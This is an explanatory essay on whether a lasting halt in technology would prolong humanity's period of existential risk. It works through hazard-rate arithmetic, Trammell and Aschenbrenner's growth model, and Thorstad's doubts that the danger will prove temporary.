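# Whether technological stagnation lengthens humanity's time of perils

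## What are the time of perils, technological stagnation and a hazard rate?

The "time of perils" is the idea that humanity is living through a short and unusually dangerous period. The danger is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For most of humanity's existence, only nature could have caused such a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons may have given people the ability to cause one themselves, and many who study the subject expect engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence to add to the danger. Proponents of the idea think the risk will drop and stay low if humanity gets through the next few centuries.

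The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined a sequence that might repeat on many planets. Life forms, intelligence evolves, and a species discovers the laws of nature, which give it the power to save and to take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit the use of that power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan thought that humanity had reached this point. In the few centuries around the present, he wrote, a species on Earth had for the first time become both a danger to itself through its own voluntary actions and able to travel to other worlds. Settling those worlds was a large part of his solution, since a disaster on one would probably spare the rest.

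Ten years earlier, in 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit had come close to the same thought when he remarked that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history" (quoted in MacAskill 2020, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*). By 2011 Parfit was calling the present the hinge of history. He wrote that if people acted wisely, humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill points out that Parfit's books assert these claims without arguing for them.

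The philosopher Toby Ord develops the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), where he argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom and that the gap is still widening. He calls the resulting level of risk unsustainable, so over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its future. Part of this is close to a truism, because a very high risk cannot last long before people either reduce it or are destroyed by it. But that shows only that the dangerous period will be short, not that safety will follow it.

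The time of perils hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that existential risk is high now and will stay high for a limited time, perhaps several centuries. The second is that if humanity survives this period, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Without the second claim, as MacAskill notes, humanity cannot expect a very long future. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad states the hypothesis in much the same way and thinks it is poorly supported.

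### The hazard rate and the chance of survival

The argument depends on how risk adds up over centuries, so it needs a more precise measure than "high" or "low". The usual measure is the hazard rate, the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that humanity has survived so far. A hazard rate of 0.1% a year means that if humanity survives to the start of a year, it has a one in a thousand chance of existential catastrophe during that year.

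To survive many years, humanity has to survive each of them in turn, so the yearly chances multiply. If the hazards in successive years are δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₃)… When δ is small, 1 − δ is very nearly e^(−δ), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. The chance S(T) of surviving until time T is then

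S(T) = exp(−sum of the hazard from now until T),

or, when the hazard varies continuously, S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ δ(t) dt). The sum in the exponent is the cumulative risk. Despite its name it is not a probability, and it can grow past 1. While it is small it nearly equals the chance of catastrophe (a cumulative risk of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance), but a cumulative risk of 1 still leaves humanity a 37% chance of being alive.

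Suppose the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year for good.

| Years from now | Cumulative risk | Chance that humanity is still there |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 693 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

The mean survival time is one divided by the hazard rate, which gives 1,000 years. The half-life, the time at which the chance of having survived falls to 50%, is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the hazard rate, or about 693 years. The mean is longer because a minority of very long survivals pull it up.

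The same formula can be applied to a time of perils, here with invented numbers. If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for 300 years and then drops to one in a million a year, humanity has a 74% chance of surviving the first 300 years. Its mean survival time, including the futures in which it doesn't, is roughly 740,000 years. If the hazard rate falls only to one in 5,000 a year, the mean is about 4,000 years. Mean survival time depends much more on how low the later risk is than on the exact length of the dangerous period.

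The most developed model of the subject comes from economics. The December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) uses "the probability of survival" to mean the chance that humanity never meets a catastrophe of its own making. This is a stricter standard, because even a constant risk of one in a million a year makes a catastrophe almost certain eventually. The probability of survival is above zero only if cumulative risk stays finite over unlimited time, which requires, roughly, a hazard rate that keeps falling towards zero.

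### Natural and human-made hazard

Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural threats out of their hazard rate. This should make little difference, because the natural risk appears to be tiny. Ord gave a simple argument for this in an AlterNet interview, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Humanity has existed for some 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% in each of them, the chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in 500 million.

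Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) quantified this reasoning in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assumed a constant natural extinction rate μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and looked for rates that would make the actual record of survival surprising. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. At their baseline rate of one in 100 million a year, a lineage would almost certainly survive that long. At about one in 870,000 a year, it is only a tenth as likely to do so as at the baseline, and at higher rates it is less likely still. They therefore concluded that the annual probability of natural extinction is likely below one in 870,000.

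This much-quoted figure uses the longest record the researchers considered and the loosest of their thresholds. For the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* alone, the bound at the same threshold is one in 87,000. It rises to one in 14,000 with a near-certainty threshold, which excludes only rates that would have given our species at most a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long.

A long survival record might reflect luck rather than safety, because only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can measure its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of this survivorship bias with four models of how long a species takes to produce observers. They conclude that where extinction rates are high, the few species that do produce observers will mostly have done so early, and so will look back on a short past. In the simplest model, in which observers arise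 by a single chance step, correcting for the bias always changed the bounds on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. The record loses its value only if observers could hardly have appeared any sooner than they did, which the researchers find implausible.

They also compared their bounds with extinction rates in the fossil record. The highest rate they cite for a typical mammal species, about one extinction per 560,000 years, is well below the bound of one in 14,000 per year but slightly above their tightest bound of one in 870,000. The tightest bound is perhaps best taken as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

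These results don't apply to new dangers, because the method works only for risks that have stayed constant or declined over the period of the record. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. Over that period, the same calculation at the loose threshold excludes only hazard rates above about 3% a year. Some risks also have both natural and human causes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a small asteroid impact that a government mistakes for a nuclear attack.

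For human-made hazard, people therefore rely on judgement. In the best-known estimate, Ord in 2020 put the chance of existential catastrophe from all sources within the next hundred years at one in six. He put the chance from natural risks at about one in 10,000. The one in six is one well-informed person's considered opinion at one date, and nobody could have measured it. Thorstad cites other estimates, though they do not all concern the same event. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapse by 2100, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same year.

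Ord's figure of one in six, spread evenly over a century, is a hazard rate of about 0.18% a year, or one in 550. That is some 1,600 times the tightest bound on the natural extinction rate. If the hazard rate never changed, humanity's mean survival time would be about 550 years and its chance of lasting another thousand years would be 16%.

### State risk and transition risk

A hazard rate measures the size of a danger but not its cause, and the cause matters a great deal when the proposal is to stop inventing things. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. One of them, state risk, comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates with the time spent there. For example, every night in a house with faulty wiring adds a little to the chance of a fire. Bostrom's example is that the longer nations live without any authority above them,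 the greater the chance that they will at some point fight a nuclear war.

A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a "step risk", comes from making a change and ends once the change is complete. Surgery carries this kind of risk, which depends far more on the surgeon's skill and the preparation than on whether the operation takes one hour or two. Bostrom thought that the creation of superintelligence, an artificial system far more capable than people in practically every field, might be a transition risk if it happened quickly.

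In a model, the hazard rate from state risk depends on the level of technology humanity has reached, while the hazard rate from transition risk depends on how fast that level is rising. The same invention can bring both. Developing the first nuclear weapons carried transition risk, and living with the arsenals has carried state risk ever since.

Human activity can create state risks as well as transition risks. Nuclear arsenals, for example, are entirely human-made and yet endanger people for as long as they exist. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), comes close to equating state risk with nature and transition risk with human activity. It argues that most existential risk is human-made and therefore that most of it probably comes from moving to new states, an inference that the nuclear example gives reason to treat with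 caution.

### Stagnation, slower growth and pauses

In the debate over the time of perils, "stagnation" means a lasting halt in the overall level of technology rather than slow growth, its everyday economic meaning. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define it as a technology level that stays at its present value forever. In such a world, governments still rise and fall, and people still use and misuse the technology they have, but they don't add to it.

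Slower growth is different, because humanity still reaches every level of technology that it would have reached anyway, only later. A temporary pause holds technology at one level until progress resumes, so it adds a limited amount of state risk, which accumulates with time. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a ten-year pause carries about a 1% chance of catastrophe, though what people learn in those years may offset this risk. Bostrom judged in 2014 that a delay of a decade would add very little state risk and might leave humanity better prepared for dangerous steps ahead. During a permanent halt, state risk keeps accumulating, which is the basis for the argument that standing still could be more dangerous than moving on.

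Stopping one line of research is not stagnation either. If a government bans research on a dangerous class of pathogens while work on vaccines and everything else continues, it changes the direction of technology, but technology still advances overall. Arguments about stagnation concern technology as a whole, so they need further premises to apply to such a ban.

A guardian is a superintelligent system tasked with protecting humanity, with the power to enforce a halt to technological progress. Stagnation under a guardian might therefore last, and for as long as it did, humanity would face whatever hazard the guardian could not remove.

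## Why might standing still be more dangerous than moving on?

The argument against a lasting halt in technology has four premises:

1. Humanity already has technology that could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. The hazard from this technology continues for as long as humanity stays at its present level.
3. Higher levels of technology are eventually much safer.
4. A lasting halt would keep humanity from reaching those levels.

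If all four are true, a halt prolongs humanity's exposure to a danger it would otherwise leave behind, and a long enough halt ends in catastrophe.

The first premise is fairly secure, although some people doubt that even a full-scale nuclear war could kill everyone. The fourth follows from the meaning of "halt". Most of the disagreement concerns the other two. If the third is false, there is no safer state to move on to, and whether it is true is a large question of its own. The second is easier to overlook. It implies that the danger depends only on the level of technology, so nothing people did during a halt, such as disarming or governing themselves better, would permanently reduce it.

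### Where the argument comes from

Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit Bostrom with making the point informally in *Superintelligence*. It follows easily from his idea of state risk, which gives people a reason to leave a dangerous condition quickly.

Leopold Aschenbrenner turned the point into an economic model in 2019, in the solo-authored first version of what is now his paper with Trammell. He warned in the abstract that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future of humanity", a stronger claim than in most later statements of the argument.

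A year later he put the case to general readers in *Securing posterity* (2020), an essay in the magazine *Works in Progress*. He argued that stagnation, which some people consider safer than growth, is "the most dangerous choice of all." In his view, humanity may be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet advanced enough to care sufficiently about safety. If progress stopped there, the danger would persist until a nuclear war or an environmental disaster destroyed us. He compared humanity to a ship on a stormy ocean, which should make for the far shore because a large enough wave will sooner or later capsize it if it stays put. The comparison works only if further progress can eventually bring humanity to safety, and if the risks along the way are not much greater than those it already faces.

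In Aschenbrenner's model, growing wealth brings the risk down, but the basic argument requires only that later technology be safer, for whatever reason. He also called his model imperfect. It describes a society that chooses its safety spending well, but countries tend to underfund safety because it is a global public good. The model also leaves out danger from the process of invention itself.

MacAskill devoted a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to stagnation. Aschenbrenner was answering people who might choose to halt technological progress, while MacAskill feared that it would stop without anyone choosing it. He argued that each discovery makes the next one harder, and that birth rates fall as countries grow richer, so there will be fewer people to do the research. He asked readers to imagine that the world's only new technologies were those from Switzerland. With a shrinking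 population, he wrote, "the entire world will be in the position of Switzerland", and humanity would be less able to deal with existential risks.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser doubts that such a forecast can be relied on much. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) points out that MacAskill draws on the economist Chad Jones, who wrote that his results were not a forecast and that artificial intelligence might keep growth going even with a declining population. This objection concerns how likely stagnation is, not how dangerous it would be.

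In the 23 December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner direct the argument at other economists, who have mostly studied the risks of growth in settings where stagnation is perfectly safe. They reply that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". This doesn't support the much stronger conclusion that some readers have drawn. Web Smith, for example, writes in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the revision in the business newsletter 2PM, that waiting never eliminates risk and that people have to outrun it. But the risk-minimising growth rate could be above zero and still far below the present one, and a world that is not perfectly safe could have a 20% chance of catastrophe per century or a chance of one in a billion.

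### The arithmetic of a dangerous period

Suppose the time of perils lasts N centuries, each with a risk r of existential catastrophe, and the risk afterwards is negligible. Humanity's chance of surviving this period is then (1 − r)^N. At r = 20%, a little above Ord's estimate of one in six, that chance is 64% if the period lasts two centuries, 33% if it lasts five and 11% if it lasts ten.

Each century that stagnation adds to the dangerous period multiplies humanity's chance of surviving it by 0.8. With five dangerous centuries ahead, a one-century halt lowers that chance from 33% to 26%, and a ten-century halt lowers it to 3.5%.

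These losses are so large because the calculation assumes that a stagnant century is as risky as a progressing one, which is unlikely. Ord's one in six is for a century in which he expected dangerous new technologies to arrive, with artificial intelligence as the largest single threat. If we remove AI and unforeseen dangers from his estimates, and discount engineered pandemics by some uncertain amount, a risk of between about 0.3% and 4% remains for a century spent at the technology level of 2020. The risk for a halt today would be higher if the AI systems of 2026 already pose a serious threat. Still, at a risk of 1% a century, a halt of one century lowers the 33% chance only to 32.4%.

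A halt that adds so little risk can easily reduce the total risk if it is temporary and people learn something from it. If five dangerous centuries follow, the halt is worthwhile if its lessons lower the risk in each of them from 20% to 19.8%. If the halted century were as dangerous as the rest, the risk in each later century would have to fall to about 16.3%. A permanent halt can't offset its own risk in this way, because no dangerous centuries follow in which people could use the lessons.

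### Hazard as a function of technology

The formula (1 − r)^N fixes the length of the dangerous period in advance. In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let that length depend on how fast technology advances. In their first model, people adopt no policies to reduce the risks, so the hazard depends only on technology.

They represent the whole state of technology at time t by a single number, A_t, and write the hazard rate as

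δ_t = δ(A_t), with δ(A) > 0 at every level A.

One level of technology might combine a widespread ability to engineer pathogens with good methods of detecting new diseases and making vaccines. The hazard δ(A) is the net result of all this. It can rise or fall from one level to the next, but A itself only rises, and it does so without limit. Cumulative risk is the hazard added up over all future time:

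cumulative risk = ∫₀^∞ δ(A_t) dt.

We can also add up the same hazard level by level instead of year by year. If technology is advancing at speed Ȧ (the dot means change per unit of time), then crossing a small step dA takes a time of dA/Ȧ. The hazard multiplied by that time is the risk that humanity runs on the step. Adding up the steps from today's level, A₀, gives

cumulative risk = ∫_{A₀}^∞ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

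Speed is now in the denominator, so a civilisation that crosses a range of technology twice as fast spends half as long there and runs half the risk. The hazard at each level stays the same because, in this model, speed itself does no harm. That would change if there were also transition risk.

In this example with invented numbers, humanity is just entering the first of three stages of technology. The annual risk of extinction is 0.1% in the first stage, 0.3% in the second, 0.1% in the third and negligible after that. Each stage lasts a century at the ordinary pace and fifty years at double pace. The table gives the chance that humanity is still alive.

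| Years from now | Permanent halt today | Ordinary pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 81.9% |
| 150 | 86.1% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| 300 | 74.1% | 60.7% | 77.9% |
| 500 | 60.7% | 60.7% | 77.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 60.7% | 77.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 60.7% | 77.9% |

Humanity reaches the dangerous second stage sooner at double pace, so its odds of survival are worse than at the ordinary pace for most of the first 150 years. At double pace, it has passed through all three stages by year 150. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more generally that people who live through an acceleration may see the hazard rising and wrongly conclude that humanity's long-run chances have fallen.

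But the example also gives some support to a halt. For 500 years, the halted civilisation does at least as well as the one moving at the ordinary pace, and only then falls behind. In the EA Forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a commenter argued that if the present risk is low and the peak ahead is very high, it is not clear that humanity should climb towards the peak, and stagnation might be better. In a model where safety lies beyond the peak, the halted civilisation always falls behind eventually, though this may take a long time.

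Faster progress helps by moving humanity past dangerous levels of technology sooner, so the advance has to last. If technology jumped ahead briefly and then dropped back to its old path, humanity would not leave those levels any sooner, and the jump would lower risk only if the higher level happened to be safer.

### Survival over unlimited time

If cumulative risk is finite, humanity has some chance of never destroying itself, and any acceleration, temporary or permanent, improves that chance. If cumulative risk is infinite, the chance is zero, and a temporary acceleration leaves it at zero, because subtracting a finite amount of risk from an infinite total still leaves an infinite total.

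In the Works in Progress essay, Aschenbrenner concluded from this that people should act as if survival were possible. If humanity is so fragile that no effort could save it, its choices make no difference to whether it has a long future. But this reasoning ignores how long a doomed civilisation would last. It might have 200 years left or 100,000, and the pace of technology could determine which.

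A permanent acceleration, unlike a temporary one, can turn an infinite cumulative risk into a finite one. Suppose the hazard is 0.1/A per century. If A grows as 1 + t, with t in centuries, cumulative risk grows without limit and humanity has no chance of surviving forever. If A grows as (1 + t)², cumulative risk totals 0.1 and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving forever. Even on the slower path, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving for 100,000 years.

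Permanent stagnation is the most extreme deceleration. If technology stays at its present level forever, the hazard stays at δ(A_t), which is above zero by assumption. Cumulative risk then grows by the same amount every year without limit, so the chance of surviving forever is zero, even if it would have been high with continued growth.

### The world sent back to 1924

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the result with a thought experiment in which a great shock returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then than it is now. But people would develop technology again and face the nuclear standoffs, the emissions-heavy industrialisation and the hazards of biotechnology a second time. With enough replays of the past century, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable. If each replay carried a 5% risk (an invented figure), the chance of avoiding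 catastrophe would fall below one half by the fourteenth replay.

This story is persuasive about resets, but a halt is different, because the danger in the story comes from technology developed in the century after 1924. A world that stayed at the level of 1924 would have neither nuclear weapons nor genetic engineering, and it is hard to think of a way its people could exterminate themselves. In the model, such a world still has no chance of surviving forever, but only because Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume some hazard at every level of technology.

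It matters a great deal whether a halt comes before or after a dangerous invention. A halt today would be too late to prevent nuclear weapons, but it might prevent something worse.

### How long is the long run?

Any constant hazard, however small, reduces the probability of survival to zero over unlimited time. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner had included a constant natural hazard in their model, every path would have had a zero probability of survival, including those on which humanity makes itself perfectly safe from its own inventions. The theorem therefore can't show that stagnation is dangerous on any timescale people care about, because that depends on the size of the hazard.

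| Risk per century during a halt | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Years until the chance of survival falls to five in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.7% | practically 0 | 80 |
| 4% | 66.5% | 1.7% | 450 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 1,800 |
| 0.3% | 97.0% | 74.0% | 6,100 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 182,000 |

The last column compares the halt with a gamble in which carrying on brings a one-in-six chance of catastrophe over the next century, as Ord estimated, and perfect safety after that. Assuming perfect safety is generous to progress, since few people expect the danger to vanish completely in 2120. Even so, if the halt carried a risk of 1% a century, humanity would be more likely to have avoided catastrophe under the halt than under the gamble for about 1,700 years after the gamble ended.

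Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries could reasonably prefer the halt in every row except the top one. But anyone who cares about the next million years should prefer the gamble in every row, because even with a risk of 0.01% a century, humanity has only a 37% chance of lasting that long. Most people who make the argument from stagnation take this longer view, and their conclusion depends on it.

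### What else stops when technology stops?

The model has a further limit, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out themselves. Their result applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up or slows down together. They construct a counterexample in which it doesn't. Let the hazard be the product of two things,

δ_t = A_t · x_t, with x_t = (1 + t)^(−2).

Here more advanced technology always brings more risk. Safety comes from x, which could stand for policies and tools that improve over time independently of the technology that is speeding up. If A grows as (1 + t)^k, cumulative risk is the integral of (1 + t)^(k−2), which is finite when k is below 1 and infinite when k is above 1. At k = 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 13.5% chance of lasting forever. Faster growth, at k = 1.5, reduces that chance to zero.

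By the same formula, if A stays at 1 forever while x continues to improve, cumulative risk is only 1 and the chance of surviving forever is 37%. In this example, a permanent halt in A is safer than any growth in it. The third premise fails for this kind of technology. The second also fails, because the hazard keeps falling even though the technology doesn't change.

Recent models of a pause in AI development include something like x. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies Bostrom's distinction between state risk and transition risk to AI models, and adds a stock of safety knowledge that reduces both as it grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has a similar structure. In its model, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would otherwise be, so the danger during a pause falls even though the AI gets no more capable.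 The figures in these models are illustrative. As Gan says, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard.

If the same were true of technology in general, the stagnation result would no longer hold. If the hazard started at 1% a century and halved with every century of stagnation, humanity would have about a 98.6% chance of never destroying itself. But if the hazard levelled off anywhere above zero, the chance of surviving forever would again be zero, although humanity might last millions of years if that level were low enough.

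Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer this by defining technology broadly enough to include advances in game theory that might make nuclear war less likely. By that definition, safety research is technological progress, and a world that continues it is not stagnating. The theorem then holds, but only for a halt that stops safety research along with everything else, and few people who want to slow technology down are asking for that.

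In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a review of MacAskill's book, the environmental philosopher Rupert Read and a co-author call the word "stagnation" a rhetorical manoeuvre for discrediting any society without economic growth. They argue that a steady state is a dynamic equilibrium in which many things keep changing. They draw on David Graeber and David Wengrow, who describe past societies that deliberately overturned entrenched institutions, including slavery.

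The objection to the word doesn't affect the formal argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's definition concerns the level of technology, not the size of the economy or the vigour of the culture, and the integral is the same if we call the halted world a steady state. The more serious part of the objection is that a society with fixed technology could still become safer, for instance by abolishing its nuclear arsenals. But institutions can also get worse. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, argues that halting technology doesn't stop society from changing, and describes the choice as one between two sets of risks. Over many centuries a halted world would probably have some reckless governments as well as wise ones, and would need safeguards that survived the reckless ones.

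Critics also suspect that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, dislike stagnation for another reason. According to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, they would count even a peaceful paradise lasting hundreds of millions of years as a disaster if it never expanded into space. Whether or not this is fair, it is separate from the time of perils argument, which is that a halted humanity would probably be destroyed. Someone with no interest in settling the galaxy could accept that argument. If we counted a permanent halt as an existential catastrophe in itself, the claim that halting leads to catastrophe would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing about extinction from it.

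Read and his co-author end with a thought experiment. They prefer a world of a million people per generation that lasts for 300,000 years to a world of 20 billion that destroys itself within a lifetime, and most people would probably agree. But for the smaller world to have even a 50% chance of lasting that long, its total hazard could be no more than about one in 433,000 a year, only twice the tightest bound on the natural extinction rate. A million people might manage that, since so few could hardly maintain large nuclear arsenals. Eight billion people at today's level of technology would first have to dismantle the arsenals and then keep anyone from rebuilding them.

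## Is there good reason to believe that the danger is temporary?

A lasting halt is the more dangerous choice only if later technology turns out to be much safer than today's. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it will be. People who expect this safety think existential risk is high now because technology has given humanity unprecedented means of destruction. But future technology will probably be far more powerful, as Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward*, so the same reasoning suggests that the danger will grow. Anyone who expects it to shrink has to explain what will reverse the trend.

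Thorstad's verdict on the time of perils hypothesis has become milder. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he called it "probably false". In a later article in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, he finds it poorly supported and the arguments for it inconclusive. His evidence supports only the milder verdict, since a claim can be true even if every argument so far offered for it is weak.

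He starts by extrapolating from a short record. Human-made existential risk has existed for less than a century, and a handful of inventions account for most of it, so the trend is weak evidence about the next ten thousand years. But it does show that we can't take a fall in risk for granted.

Thorstad has added in discussion that the hypothesis describes an unusual path, in which risk rises sharply, soon drops to almost nothing and stays there forever. Few things in nature behave like that, so he thinks we should give the hypothesis a very low probability unless there is a positive argument for it. Some defenders reply that the surprising part is the sharp rise. They argue that humanity has survived too long for the risk to have always been high, so anyone who believes the present estimates already believes in a sudden jump, and a return to the old level is no stranger than a permanent plateau.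 Others answer that if such jumps are rare, we should expect the new level to persist.

We can't settle much from this exchange, because the answer depends on which comparison we choose. A patient's risk of death usually returns to normal after an infection, but may never return to normal after cancer. We need to know what would bring humanity's risk down.

### Why so much depends on the hypothesis

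Thorstad's main subject is the value of reducing existential risk, and he begins with a simple model from Ord. In this model, every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth at r = 20% and 999 at r = 0.1%.

Suppose people now cut this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If each century is worth v, surviving this one is worth v/r, counting this century and all those we can expect to follow. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv. The r cancels because a higher risk gives people more to remove but also shortens the future they can expect. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%.

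More generous assumptions help less than one might expect. If the nth century from now is n times as valuable as this one, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth half a century. If it is n² times as valuable, the gain is 4.5 centuries. If every century is equally valuable, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century. The gains are enormous when the risk starts low. In the n² case, removing a tenth of a 0.2% risk is worth almost 50,000 centuries.

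The time of perils hypothesis changes this by letting risk be high now and low later. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the later risk is r_l, then the gain from the same cut is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) · V_safe, with V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l.

The first part covers the dangerous period and cannot exceed v. Nearly all the possible gain comes from the second part, the improved chance of reaching a safe future. Thorstad calculates the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%.

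| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The running text of the article's penultimate draft gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1% and N = 2. The formula gives 16, as in the table.)

The time of perils hypothesis makes risk reduction hugely valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

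His broader claim that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk doesn't always hold in this model. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) rises with r as long as N is smaller than 1/r. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, the same proportional cut in risk is worth more when the present risk is 20% than when it is 10%.

The formula for the value of the whole future also shows how much a delay would reduce that value. With r = 20%, N = 2 and a later risk of 0.01%, the future is worth about 6,400 centuries. One additional century at 20% risk would reduce that by 1,280, eight times what the cut in risk would gain. If the additional century carried a risk of only 1%, because technology had halted, the loss would be about 63. But if the risk stayed at 20% forever, the additional century would cause no loss, because no safe period would follow.

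The longer the future we have in mind, the lower the later risk must fall. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) discusses Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth more than 100 million lives. Bostrom assumed that humanity might last another billion years. To have a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long at a constant risk, humanity would need a risk below about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6.) That is roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%, so he thinks it is misleading to call Bostrom's reduction small.

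This objection is strong if risk is constant. But if the time of perils hypothesis is true, later generations will face a very low risk anyway, so a small cut in this century's risk slightly raises the chance of a vast future. Thorstad largely sets the hypothesis aside in that paper, so the paper's conclusion can't count as further evidence against the hypothesis.

### Growing wiser

Sagan, like Ord, thought the danger came from power without wisdom, and warned that humanity would surely destroy itself if it went on accumulating "only power and not wisdom". On this view, the time of perils ends when humanity becomes wise enough to handle its power. Thorstad complains that neither explains in any detail what becoming wise would involve, why we should expect it, or how it would reduce the risk so far and so fast.

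Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise during this century. Prejudices might recede, and people might get used to thinking about global risks and distant probabilities. Thorstad doesn't find this unreasonable, but he considers such trends moderate, familiar, and much too weak to end the time of perils on their own. He also notes that Bostrom attributes the hope to an optimist and doesn't claim that these changes would be enough to end it.

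Ord's version is more ambitious. He treats humanity as a single agent that is still very young and could acquire virtues of its own, including prudence, patience and unity. A group can have qualities that its members lack, so humanity might become more patient even if the average person didn't.

Thorstad considers whether political unity would make the danger temporary. A divided world underinvests in safety because each government looks after its own people. But many nations, he says, already contain at least 5% of the world's population, and two contain more than 15%. Uniting them would multiply the population each government cares about by at most twenty, so existential risk would matter at most twenty times as much to the united government. If the risk fell only in proportion to that added concern, it would drop from 20% a century to 1%. Reaching 0.1% would require a 200-fold reduction,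 and reaching 0.01% would require a 2,000-fold reduction.

The limit of twenty is less firm than it looks. Only China and India have at least 5% of the world's population. The United States has a little over 4%, and Britain and France, both nuclear powers, have under 1% each, which makes the factor more than 100 for them. More importantly, Thorstad's figure limits how much more a government would care about the danger, not how much safer the world would become. Countries sometimes take risks only because they fear that a rival will take them first, and a united world would remove that motive entirely, whatever the size of the countries. But a government that cares twenty times as much may not reduce the risk nearly as much, and a world government could bring dangers of its own.

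Thorstad is similarly doubtful about patience. Some countries have appointed commissioners or set up citizens' assemblies to represent future generations, and these have drawn more attention to the climate. But he can't see such reforms persuading largely impatient people to make great sacrifices for the distant future, and he suspects that voters would reject a government much more patient than they are. However, a risk of 20% a century also threatens people alive now, so reducing it wouldn't depend entirely on concern for distant generations.

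Thorstad allows that some combination of virtues might be enough. Three separate improvements, each cutting the risk by a factor of 13, would together cut it by a factor of more than 2,000. Nobody has yet shown that improvements of this size are likely.

Even if wisdom does end the time of perils, stagnation might not prolong it. A halt in technology would stop humanity's power from growing while people could still become wiser, so the danger might end sooner than it would with continued progress. The danger would then be temporary, as the hypothesis claims, but the argument against stagnation would fail because it assumes that technology is what brings safety. Defenders of that argument could reply that wisdom also depends on progress, perhaps because prosperous societies find it easier to educate their people and to cooperate, but they would then have to show how strong the connection is.

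### Settling other planets

Space settlement fits the argument against stagnation better, since humanity can't yet support a self-sufficient population on another planet. Like Sagan, the astronomer Ćirković has put his hopes in it, and he argues that it is humanity's only viable prospect for long-term survival. Elon Musk gives concern for humanity's long-term survival as one of his main reasons for wanting to settle Mars.

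Thorstad agrees that settlement would protect humanity from natural disasters, because an asteroid or a supervolcano is very unlikely to destroy life on two planets in quick succession. But natural disasters account for almost none of the risk that worries pessimists. On Ord's estimates, eliminating all natural risk would reduce the total risk for the next hundred years from 16.67% to 16.66%. A second planet might also help against climate change, but that risk is only one in a thousand.

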